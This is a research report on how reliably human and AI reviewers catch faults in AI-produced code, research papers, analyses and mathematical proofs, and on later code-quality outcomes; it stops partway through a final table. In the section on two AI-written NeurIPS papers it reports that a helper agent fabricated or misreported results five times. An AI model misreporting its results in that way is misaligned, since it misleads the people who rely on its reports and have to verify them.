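The calculation gives a very different result if a fifth of all defects break a rule that neither the people nor the models know. Everyone misses those defects, so to keep the same overall detection rates, people must find 62.5% of the other defects and each AI reviewer must find 87.5%.

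| AI reviewers | Share escaping if all reviewers are independent | Share escaping if a fifth of defects are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 15% | 24% |
| Two | 4.5% | 20.5% |
| Three | 1.4% | 20.1% |

The first AI reviewer still halves the number of escaped defects. The second and third catch almost no more, because they cannot detect nearly all of the defects that remain. Each reviewer's detection rate is the same in both columns, so measuring reviewers one at a time would not reveal that they mostly miss the same defects.

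Real AI reviewers seem to behave more like the right-hand column. Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol. A single review found 57% of the bugs, so three independent reviewers with that rate would together find 92%. The combined review found 61% in its top five findings. Combining reviews from three different models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, gave 60%. The agent that merged the reviews may have discarded some correct findings, so shared blind spots may not explain the whole shortfall. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to be more comprehensive raised its score to 63% and cost far less than combining reviews.

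Zietsman argues that the overlap could be greater when a model reviews code written by the same model, because the misunderstanding that caused a bug could also hide it. Among the agent-written pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified as having an AI review, 84% had a review from the same product that wrote the code. Their data don't include known bugs, so they can't show whether these reviews missed more of them. The benchmark can't show this either, because its changes go back to 2015, long before coding agents.

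Yang and colleagues conclude that teams should skip human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes. They also recommend that companies build a version of the benchmark from their own history. A team would trace each bug that reached its users back to the change that introduced it, then run the AI reviewer on that change as it looked at the time. The team could then estimate how many of the defects missed by people the AI finds in that codebase, which it needs to know before it drops human review.

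## How well experts check AI-produced papers, analyses and proofs

Software teams often learn of a missed bug when users run into it. Researchers rarely get such a signal, and a wrong finding can stand for years before another group repeats the work. Anthropic says its model already leads about a quarter of the company's research, so people increasingly have to judge AI-written papers, analyses and proofs with fewer aids than code reviewers have.

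### Why research is harder to check than code

Researchers usually can't write down the correct output in advance and test for it, as programmers often can, because they run a study to find out what the output is. They can test parts of the work, such as whether the code adds up a column properly, but they can't test whether the conclusion is right.

Attempts to reproduce a result can also fail because researchers didn't report how they treated missing values, restricted the sample or transformed variables (*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, 2026).

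In an invented example, researchers compare 100 people who took a training course with 100 who did not. Of the trained people, 60 have jobs and earn an average of $2,200 a month. Of the untrained people, 75 have jobs and earn an average of $2,000. The wage field is empty for everyone without a job. If the code drops empty fields, the course appears to raise monthly wages by $200. If the code counts them as zero, average earnings are $1,320 with the course and $1,500 without it, so the course appears to lower earnings by $180. Both versions run without errors and produce a normal-looking table. Unless the paper mentions the choice, a reader has to open the code to discover it.

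A correct finding can still be worthless if it repeats a known result or answers an easier question than the one that matters. Often only someone who knows the field will notice.

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before publication, is a weak filter for AI-produced papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice given a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

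### What the original authors found in two AI-written papers

Kirgis and colleagues therefore took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. Researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

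One paper was about whether people can break down a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control those traits by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because new data differ from its training data. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the persona paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

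The published reviews show what the reviewers had to examine to find the faults.

| Fault | What revealed it |
|---|---|
| The agent tried a few signals inside the model and concluded that none could work | Comparing the conclusion with the list of experiments |
| The main text and the appendix gave different rules for raising the alarm | Reading one against the other |
| The proposed detector closely matched existing methods | Knowing two earlier papers |
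| The agent rebuilt a rival method instead of running the original | Knowing that its code was public |
| The score for each trait could be circular | Comparing how the agent trained the model with how it measured success |
| The agent picked five traits by hand, and the results did not extend to ten | Asking why it chose those five |

The circular score shows that an experiment can run properly and still have a fault that is hard to notice. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured formality by counting words from a list of formal words. A model that had only learned the vocabulary would score well.

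Rerunning the code would have exposed few of these faults. The serious problems lay in the choice of data and in what the agents concluded from it. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the code and logs. In five cases a helper agent had made up or misreported a result, but the main agent noticed each time.

Finding them took rare expertise. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, could confirm that the failed signals don't work because he knew this from his own research. Grading in such depth takes experts days, so the study covers only two papers. The agents' writing made the task harder. Even after Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents for a more readable version, Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

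AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents' review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its final reviews mentioned the hand-picked traits and the general claim drawn from a few failed signals. But it listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The tool also tended to give a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were poor, these results don't show whether it would have recognised a good one.

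The study is better evidence of what checking requires than of what agents can now do. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings, but newer models have since come out.

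Some faults leave no trace in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that take research from an idea to a manuscript, looking for poorly chosen benchmarks, test data that leaked into training, misused metrics, and selective reporting of the best results. Checkers who had the logs and code detected these faults far better than those who had only the paper.

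Experts who see only the paper can miss selective reporting. If an agent tries 20 worthless variations of a method, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold for significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the trials are independent. The paper can then present a single positive result, while the other 19 attempts appear only in the log.

### How ideas fare once someone tests them

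People often judge AI research before it is carried out, when they decide which of a model's proposals to test. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested those judgments by recruiting 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and others by a language model. Reviewers scored each idea beforehand and again after seeing the results. The table gives the average changes in score, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

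| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone ran an experiment, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, rating them 6.00 and the human ones 4.83. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored 4.13 and the human ones 4.78, a difference that could be chance. The study therefore shows that experts overrated the AI's ideas before the experiments, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones.

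A reviewer who reads a proposal has to guess how the experiment will turn out. Reviewers apparently guessed more optimistically about the AI's proposals, perhaps because a model can write a convincing plan without information about which step tends to fail in practice. The model behind these ideas is now old, and a current one might propose better experiments. But the reviewers' mistake matters for laboratories where people set the priorities and agents do the work, because those people still choose between proposals.

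### Checking published analyses with and without AI

A finished analysis gives the checker more to work with, because the data and code already exist. In the largest randomized test of such checking with AI, 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published results in quantitative social science. Some teams worked without AI, some worked with its help, and "AI-led" teams had an AI do the checking with as little guidance as possible.

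*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance brought no measurable advantage. It left most outcomes unchanged but was associated with finding fewer major errors. In an earlier version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams, and human-only teams found significantly more than either. These differences in counts don't show what share of the errors any group caught.

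The teams also proposed robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with other reasonable choices, such as a different treatment of missing wages. Teams in which people did the main work were 25 percentage points more likely than AI-led teams to propose comprehensive checks and 33 points more likely to carry them out.

The result resembles that of the experiment in which developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews found no more of the serious problems than they did alone. Both studies used models that are now out of date. Agents have become far better at reproducing published results over the past two years, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who cite *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by some of the same researchers. That progress is in getting the published numbers out of the published code, whereas Brodeur's teams also had to notice when the code was wrong.

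Brodeur and colleagues see a use for AI in checking papers that no person would otherwise check, because AI working alone reproduced results 37% of the time. A successful reproduction is useful, but it shows only that the data and code yield the reported numbers. In the wage example, an AI could reproduce the $200 gain exactly and never question the missing people. A failed reproduction is harder to interpret because the paper or the AI may be at fault, so a person still has to find out which.

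Scientists who use AI to write their analysis code could also catch many errors earlier. *More Code, Less Validation* (O'Brien et al., 2025) surveyed 868 scientists who program. The best predictor of how productive they felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. Inexperienced programmers and people who made little use of practices such as testing and code review also reported larger gains. The survey didn't examine anyone's code, so it can't show how many errors they missed. But it suggests that scientists may judge these tools by how much code they get, and few of their projects have a second reader who would find the mistakes.

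Working in a team doesn't guarantee that a second person will check the work either. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, Farach and colleagues (2026) asked teams to produce an empirical paper with several AI tools. Their pilot suggested that material piled up faster than the teams could assess it together, and that private AI sessions left members without a shared understanding of the work.

### AI reviewers on papers in Nature journals

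Some conferences and journals now use AI to review manuscripts. The AAAI conference ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) evaluated the quality of AI reviews. They collected the official human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and had three AI models review the same early versions of the manuscripts, with access to the figures, supplements and any code.

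The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms, and 45 scientists judged those in their own subfields. For each criticism, a scientist decided whether it was correct and, if so, rated its significance from 0 to 2. If the rating was above 0, the scientist also judged the evidence for the criticism. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper as points of comparison.

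| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Sufficient evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 did better overall than the best human reviewer, and the other two models did about as well. All three made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones tended to be more important.

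The design may have helped the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter bar for the AI, but it may also have raised the average significance of the AI reviewers' criticisms by giving them reason to leave out minor ones. The AI reviewers also had to support each point with quotations, which human reviewers often don't do.

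About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Scientists judged 82% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the criticisms that people had also made, though fewer were highly significant.

AI reviewers can find such problems by reading code, among other ways. Three quarters of the papers came with source code, which human reviewers often lack the time to inspect. One paper presented a method for speeding up simulations of moving molecules. At each step, its program solved an equation using a table of how much earlier results overlapped. As similar results accumulate, rows of such a table can become almost identical, and the equation may no longer have a reliable solution. The manuscript described no safeguard. An AI reviewer found the line that passed the table to the solver unchecked, ran it on a table with this flaw and got an error.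 The test confirmed that the program could fail, but not that it had failed in any of the published simulations.

The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers didn't share. Between 14% and 18% of the AI's criticisms were incorrect, and three of the weaknesses explained most of these errors: the AI reviewers didn't know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, or made too much of minor issues. An author who follows an incorrect criticism may add a pointless experiment or "correct" a standard method, so someone who knows the subject has to check which criticisms are right. The scientists spent about 4.3 hours on each assessment of a paper's reviews.

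Replacing a whole panel of human reviewers with AI would lose many of their criticisms. The three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the places that human reviewers had criticised but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. When the researchers paired criticisms from two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviews. Part of that gap arises because the AI reviews listed fewer criticisms. If two reviews share two points, those matches make up 8% of the pairs when each review lists five points, but only about 2.5% when each lists nine.

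Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them. Their evidence supports adding an AI review, especially for papers with code. It can't show how many errors the human or AI reviewers missed, because nobody had a full list of the errors in the 82 papers.

### From 700 Erdős problems to 13 meaningful answers

Reviewers of AI-produced mathematics have to check whether a result is new, even though the field seems easier to check because a proof is either valid or not. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,179 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been "open for decades". GPT-5 had instead found existing papers with the solutions. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's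 explanation that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

Google DeepMind then published unusually complete figures on a more systematic attempt. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems the site still listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a built-in AI checker discarded those it classified as wrong.

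| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that appeared to be new, in whole or in part | 5 |

Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, first went through the answers quickly and kept 27 candidates. Specialists then studied these closely and asked outside experts when they weren't sure a result was new. The team didn't have enough specialists to read every answer, so it accepted that the first round might produce some wrong judgments.

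The AI checker made the job possible but left most of the errors in. Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed. With so many flawed answers, graders who caught 90% of them would still have passed about 14 false proofs, alongside the 13 meaningful ones.

Fifty answers were technically correct but pointless. Some problems on the site lacked a condition that Erdős had intended, which made them trivial. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one. Eight of the remaining 13 answers contained nothing new. In five cases Aletheia had found a published solution, and in three it had produced a proof that later turned out to exist already.

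Checking for earlier solutions and for the intended meaning took longer than any other step. During these checks, the number of apparently new results fell from nine to five. One of the excluded answers was to a problem nearly identical to one from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without giving credit. They searched Aletheia's logs for signs of copying, but logs can't show everything a model learned in training.

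The team's experts thought that none of the five new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise. One of the results led to a paper after people and AI generalised it.

The figures are useful as a record of human effort, since the team had to grade about 15 answers for each meaningful one and 40 for each one that contained something new. Most announcements of AI proofs don't disclose how many problems the AI attempted, as *OEIS Open* (2026) points out, so readers can't make the same calculation for them. It would be misleading to call 13 out of 700 the agent's success rate at proving theorems, because the 13 include solutions it looked up and nobody graded the answers that the AI checker had thrown out. Models have also improved greatly since December 2025, so the share of flawed proofs is probably lower now.

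### What a Lean proof certifies

Mathematicians can avoid much of this grading with a formal proof, which they or an AI write in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A Lean file contains the definitions, the statement to prove and the proof. A small core program called the kernel then verifies that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If a step is missing, the check fails, even if the argument sounds convincing.

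A successful check shows that the formal statement is true if the axioms are, provided the kernel has no bug. Nobody has to trust the author or read the proof. If a proof fills 200 pages and its statement and definitions fill one, people can concentrate on that one page.

People still have to read that page carefully. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, says that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. A faithful formal version requires that for each such n there are numbers p and q with

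p + q = n, and both p and q are prime.

Suppose the formal version of Goldbach's conjecture requires only that p *or* q is prime. Then p = 2 and q = n − 2 always work, and the proof takes one line. Lean would rightly accept it as a proof of the statement as written, but it has no bearing on the actual conjecture. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Any statement about all whole numbers that are both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers.

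A checker must also make sure that the proof is complete. Lean lets authors write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore notes that the formal proofs from the system LeanMarathon contained no "sorry". Authors can also add their own axioms, and a careless one could make anything provable. Software can easily search for both.

No program can determine what a mathematician meant. For Erdős-75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that Bloom's site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then found that Erdős's wording was flawed and that he had intended something else. A formal version faithful to the published text would have had the same flaw. *OEIS Open* reduces this risk by using conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. These are presumably easier to state exactly, and one can check a formal definition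 against the sequence's known terms.

Formal proofs also don't solve the problems that took Feng's team the longest. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem is already in the literature, whether its author has credited earlier ideas, or whether it is important. Because mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of their literature into Lean, an AI that has to work in it can draw on fewer known results.

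### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

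The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719. A sign error, such as a minus in place of a plus, had invalidated the argument in one of them and affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this includes only problems that someone found quickly and is not an estimate of how many there are.

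About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI has said that results without one could contain errors, and it plans to add more formal proofs. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 still depend on people to check the whole argument. If a specialist needed two weeks for each, an invented and perhaps optimistic figure, checking them all would take one person more than eight years. The work is also hard to divide, because few people can judge a proof in any given specialty.

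The main obstacle to checking some manuscripts may be that experts can't understand them, rather than that they lack time. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". One reader's reaction doesn't show that the proof is wrong, or that most of the manuscripts are this hard to read. But if specialists can't follow a proof, they can't find its errors or use its ideas elsewhere. A Lean proof would make them confident in the result but wouldn't help them understand it.

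OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Close reading of an earlier release revealed problems that a Lean check of the proofs would have missed. In August the company published ten results in mathematics and computer science in a paper of nearly 250 pages. After several days with it, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. The experts recognised the borrowed ideas because they knew the recent literature.

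## What happens to code quality after changes are accepted

If reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects in AI-written code, more defects should turn up later as fixes, failures and programs that are hard to change, though this is uncertain. Even before AI, the link McIntosh found between review and later defects mostly disappeared when Krutauz and colleagues reran the analysis. Any harm from less thorough review may also take months to appear, and some common measures would miss it.

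### How later problems show up, and when

| Measure | What it records | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Changes that someone undid | Hours to weeks | Leaves out faults that nobody noticed or that someone fixed another way |
| Follow-up fixes | Later repairs to the same code | Days to months | It is hard to tell which change caused the fault |
| Churn | Lines that someone soon rewrote or deleted | Weeks to months | Improvements count too |
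| Warnings and complexity | Patterns that an analysis program flags | None | Many are harmless, and totals grow with the code |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws an attacker could use | Up to years | Someone has to look for them |
| Incidents | Failures that affect users | Until the faulty code runs | Companies publish few of them in detail |
| Ease of modification | Time another programmer needs to change the code | Until the next change | Requires an experiment |

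Even a simple count of fixes depends on technical choices. To find the change that introduced a bug, researchers often use an algorithm called SZZ, which traces the repaired lines back through the project's history. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a study in which using a different method to compare file versions changed the results for 6% to 13% of bug fixes.

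Growing volume can hide a problem in two ways. The simpler one is that the count can rise while the rate barely changes, as with the hypothetical team that tripled its output.

The other comes from the delay. Suppose a team eventually reverts 2% of its changes, always six months after merging them, and calculates its revert rate by dividing each month's reverts by the same month's merges. If output is constant, the result is 2%. If output starts growing by 10% a month, the result falls to 1.1% within six months, even though the code is no better, because the reverts come from an earlier, smaller batch of changes. Most reverts happen sooner than this, so the distortion is probably small for them, but it could be large for vulnerabilities. Tracking each month's changes for the same length of time avoids this distortion.

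### Projects that adopted Cursor

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from open-source projects that began using Cursor, the AI code editor from METR's first trial. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 of these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor, matching them on programming language and earlier trends in activity. They dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and followed both groups until August 2025. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, as did the later study of the company that doubled its output.

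| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% (could be chance) |
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Warnings from static analysis | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (could be chance) |

Static analysis means checking code for suspicious patterns without running it. The complexity score estimates how hard code is for a person to follow. (The paper's discussion gives a rise of about 25% for complexity, but its results table has 42%.)

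Commits rose 55% in the first month and 15% in the second. After that, the projects were no faster than the comparison group, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

These totals are weak evidence about whether the new code was worse. A project that grows from 10,000 lines with 100 warnings to 13,000 lines with 130 has 30% more warnings but the same number per line. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. So most of the increase came from having more code. But projects still have to maintain that code, and Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases.

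The researchers' models also link rising complexity and warnings to slower work the following month, which suggests a cycle in which fast coding creates problems that slow the project down. This cycle can't be the main reason the speed gain disappeared, because they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the gain from Cursor, and it rose by 42%. They consider it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. The speed gain persisted in months when developers were still editing the Cursor configuration.

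The study is weaker evidence about review because it didn't measure how carefully anyone read the code. The median project also had only three contributors and 18 pull requests in its history, so many projects probably had little formal review to begin with. The study measured warnings and complexity, not defects. The comparison group may have used other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller, and the models used were from 2024 and early 2025 and are now far out of date.

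### Warnings and security flaws in AI-written commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked at individual commits instead of whole projects. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories, using data up to March 2026. Each commit carried the signature of one of five AI coding tools. They ran static analysis on each changed file before and after the commit to separate new problems from old ones, then checked whether the new ones were still in the latest version.

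About 9% of the AI-written commits introduced at least one problem that the analysis could detect, for a total of 484,366 problems. Of these, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 security problems for each one they removed.

By the time of the study, 22.7% of the problems were still in the code. The other 77% were not all fixed deliberately, since a problem also disappears when someone deletes the file. Older problems did not consistently survive less often than newer ones. The number of surviving problems rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 in February 2026, mainly because AI tools were writing so many more commits.

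The main limitation is that Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones. Human programmers also leave unused variables behind, so the study can't show that AI code is worse. The totals also depend heavily on a few commits. Problems that could make a program fail appeared in 1,650 commits, or about one in 180, but those commits averaged 17.5 such problems each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and judged about 14% to be false alarms.

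The security count needs even more caution. More than a third of the flags concerned code that assembles file paths, which is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the path. Static analysis would also miss most errors like the ones Dissanayake's participants overlooked, such as a billing function that ignores refunds, because nothing in the code looks suspicious.

Some of the individual cases are clearer because the history shows who wrote the fault and who removed it.

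- In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, the coding agent Devin passed on a variable called "cache" that didn't exist. The function would fail whenever that line ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it.
- In Microsoft's Data Formulator, GitHub Copilot inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query. An attacker who controlled the name could have run their own database commands. The flaw stayed for several weeks.
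- In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant and never defined the constant. A maintainer added it three weeks later.

These are plausible failures of review, because an attentive reader could have spotted any of them in the changed code, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether anyone reviewed the commits. Similarly, a production incident is useful evidence about review only if a first-hand account shows both that AI wrote the faulty change and how people checked it.

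### Whether agents' code gets rewritten sooner

If reviewers accepted poor code from agents, other developers might soon have to rewrite it. Rahman and colleagues describe five studies that tested versions of this idea and reached different conclusions.

| Study | What the researchers followed | Agents' code compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines added by a commit, for up to three weeks | Slightly less likely to remain unchanged |
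| Xia and Miller | Every line added in 182 repositories, for up to a year | Replaced about as often, but more often to fix a defect |
| Kraishan | Later commits to a pull request's most-changed file, for 90 days | Changed less often or equally often, depending on the agent |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Later pull requests that fixed the same file, within 30 days | More likely to need a fix (odds 1.62 times as high) |
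| Sawada and colleagues | Reasons for later changes to new files | Changed mostly to extend features, while people's files were changed mostly to fix bugs |

Rahman and colleagues analysed the same set of code in many ways to find out why such results conflict. The set contained 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, and agents wrote roughly half of the pull requests. The pull requests dated from before August 2025, and the researchers tracked the lines until the end of that year.

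An earlier analysis of this code by the same researchers found that 28% of the lines agents wrote had been modified by the end of the study period, compared with 34.5% of the lines people wrote. Within the same project, an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be modified at any given moment when each pull request counted equally. When each line counted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

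Including folders of generated code or code copied from other projects also had a large effect, raising the share of human lines that someone modified from 30% to 50%. Developers replace such code wholesale, and those folders held about a third of the human lines but under 4% of the agents'. The researchers also sorted changes by purpose, using a keyword search that treated "auth" as a sign of preventive work. The search matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, which made agents' code appear to need far more preventive maintenance than people's.

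The new study ran 88 combinations of such choices. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, almost never appeared to be modified sooner than human code, and often lasted longer. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed earlier modification when every line counted as independent evidence. When the researchers accounted for single commits often changing many lines in the same repository, only three did, which is no more than chance would produce. Xia and Miller's finding of extra defect fixes also depended on how the fixes are classified.

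There is therefore no good evidence that projects throw away agents' code unusually quickly. But code that lasts longer isn't necessarily good. Developers may leave it alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to risk a change. High churn is also ambiguous. *Agentic Much? (2026)* points out that agents make it easy to build several versions of something and discard most of them, which can be a sensible way to work. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), a file's recent history was a better predictor of when someone would modify it than who had written it.

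The widely quoted figures from GitClear, a code analysis company, are weaker evidence still. GitClear reports that developers now revise code sooner after writing it. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), GitClear compared the years before and after Copilot's release and did not identify which code AI had written. Other changes in those years could have contributed to the earlier revisions.

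### Who does the repairs

Average quality could hold steady while the work of maintaining it falls on fewer people. He and colleagues, in their study of the company that doubled its output, cite research by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which AI left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. According to that paper's title, AI-assisted programming "Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers". The reason may be that less experienced contributors submit more code and the same few experts have to correct it. A project's overall output could then rise while its most knowledgeable members get less of their own work done.

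Studies differ on how much of this work agents do. Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the later maintenance on files that agents had created. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made about 70% of the fixes that followed their own pull requests. Both figures can be right, because the first covers all kinds of later changes, while the second covers only confirmed fixes in the first 30 days, when a developer may simply tell the agent to correct its mistake. Rahman and colleagues also found that people made most of the modifications to agents' code, under every counting method they used. When an agent modified the code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it.

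People will therefore need to understand this code as long as they do most of the work on it. None of these figures measures how long a repair took or whether the person making it struggled.

### An experiment that found no penalty for later developers

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether AI-assisted code is harder for someone else to change. In the first phase, participants completed 76 solutions that added a feature to a Java web application, 39 with AI assistance and 37 without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of these solutions to extend without AI tools. Seventy-five finished. Across both phases, 95% of the participants were professional developers.

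People who took over AI-assisted code needed a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for people who took over code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The two groups' finished code scored about the same on CodeHealth, a measure of maintainability.

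This is good evidence against a very large slowdown, but not against a moderate one. With 75 people, the experiment had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. A second statistical analysis found that work on code written by habitual AI users could plausibly be anywhere from 46% faster to 33% slower. About half of the participants did not work in a single sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates.

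The study could also have missed a problem because it analysed only solutions that passed the tests, and two thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted one. If confusing AI-assisted code had made more people give up, the completion times would not reflect it. The programmers who wrote the original code had mostly worked with or without AI as they preferred, and those without AI included more advanced Java programmers. That difference in skill should have made the AI-assisted code look worse, so it strengthens the finding of no penalty.

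The experiment took place in late 2024, and the AI tools used were mainly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. No participant handed the entire task to an autonomous agent. Participants had to get the code working themselves, and the application was small enough for a newcomer to learn in an afternoon. Borg works for CodeScene, the company behind the CodeHealth measure, but the completion times don't depend on it.

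One participant's solution helps to explain how these results can fit with the Cursor study. This person tried to use AI as much as possible and added 10,788 lines, compared with a median of 123 among participants using AI. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution still received the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase, because the score is an average across the code and does not penalise volume. AI-assisted code may be about as easy to work with per line as other code, while projects accumulate more of it than they need. The remaining 9% rise in complexity in the Cursor study suggests that the amount of code isn't the only difference, but the experiment by Borg and colleagues could not have detected a difference that small.

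### Why steady outcomes are hard to interpret

At the company that doubled its output, substantive review became much rarer while the share of reverts stayed roughly flat. At least four explanations fit that pattern, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What else should be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI reviewers still catch enough | Changes that skipped human review contain few serious defects | Have experts inspect a random sample of them |
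| AI writes better code than before | Code has fewer defects when it arrives for review | Inspect submissions before review, for similar tasks, over several years |
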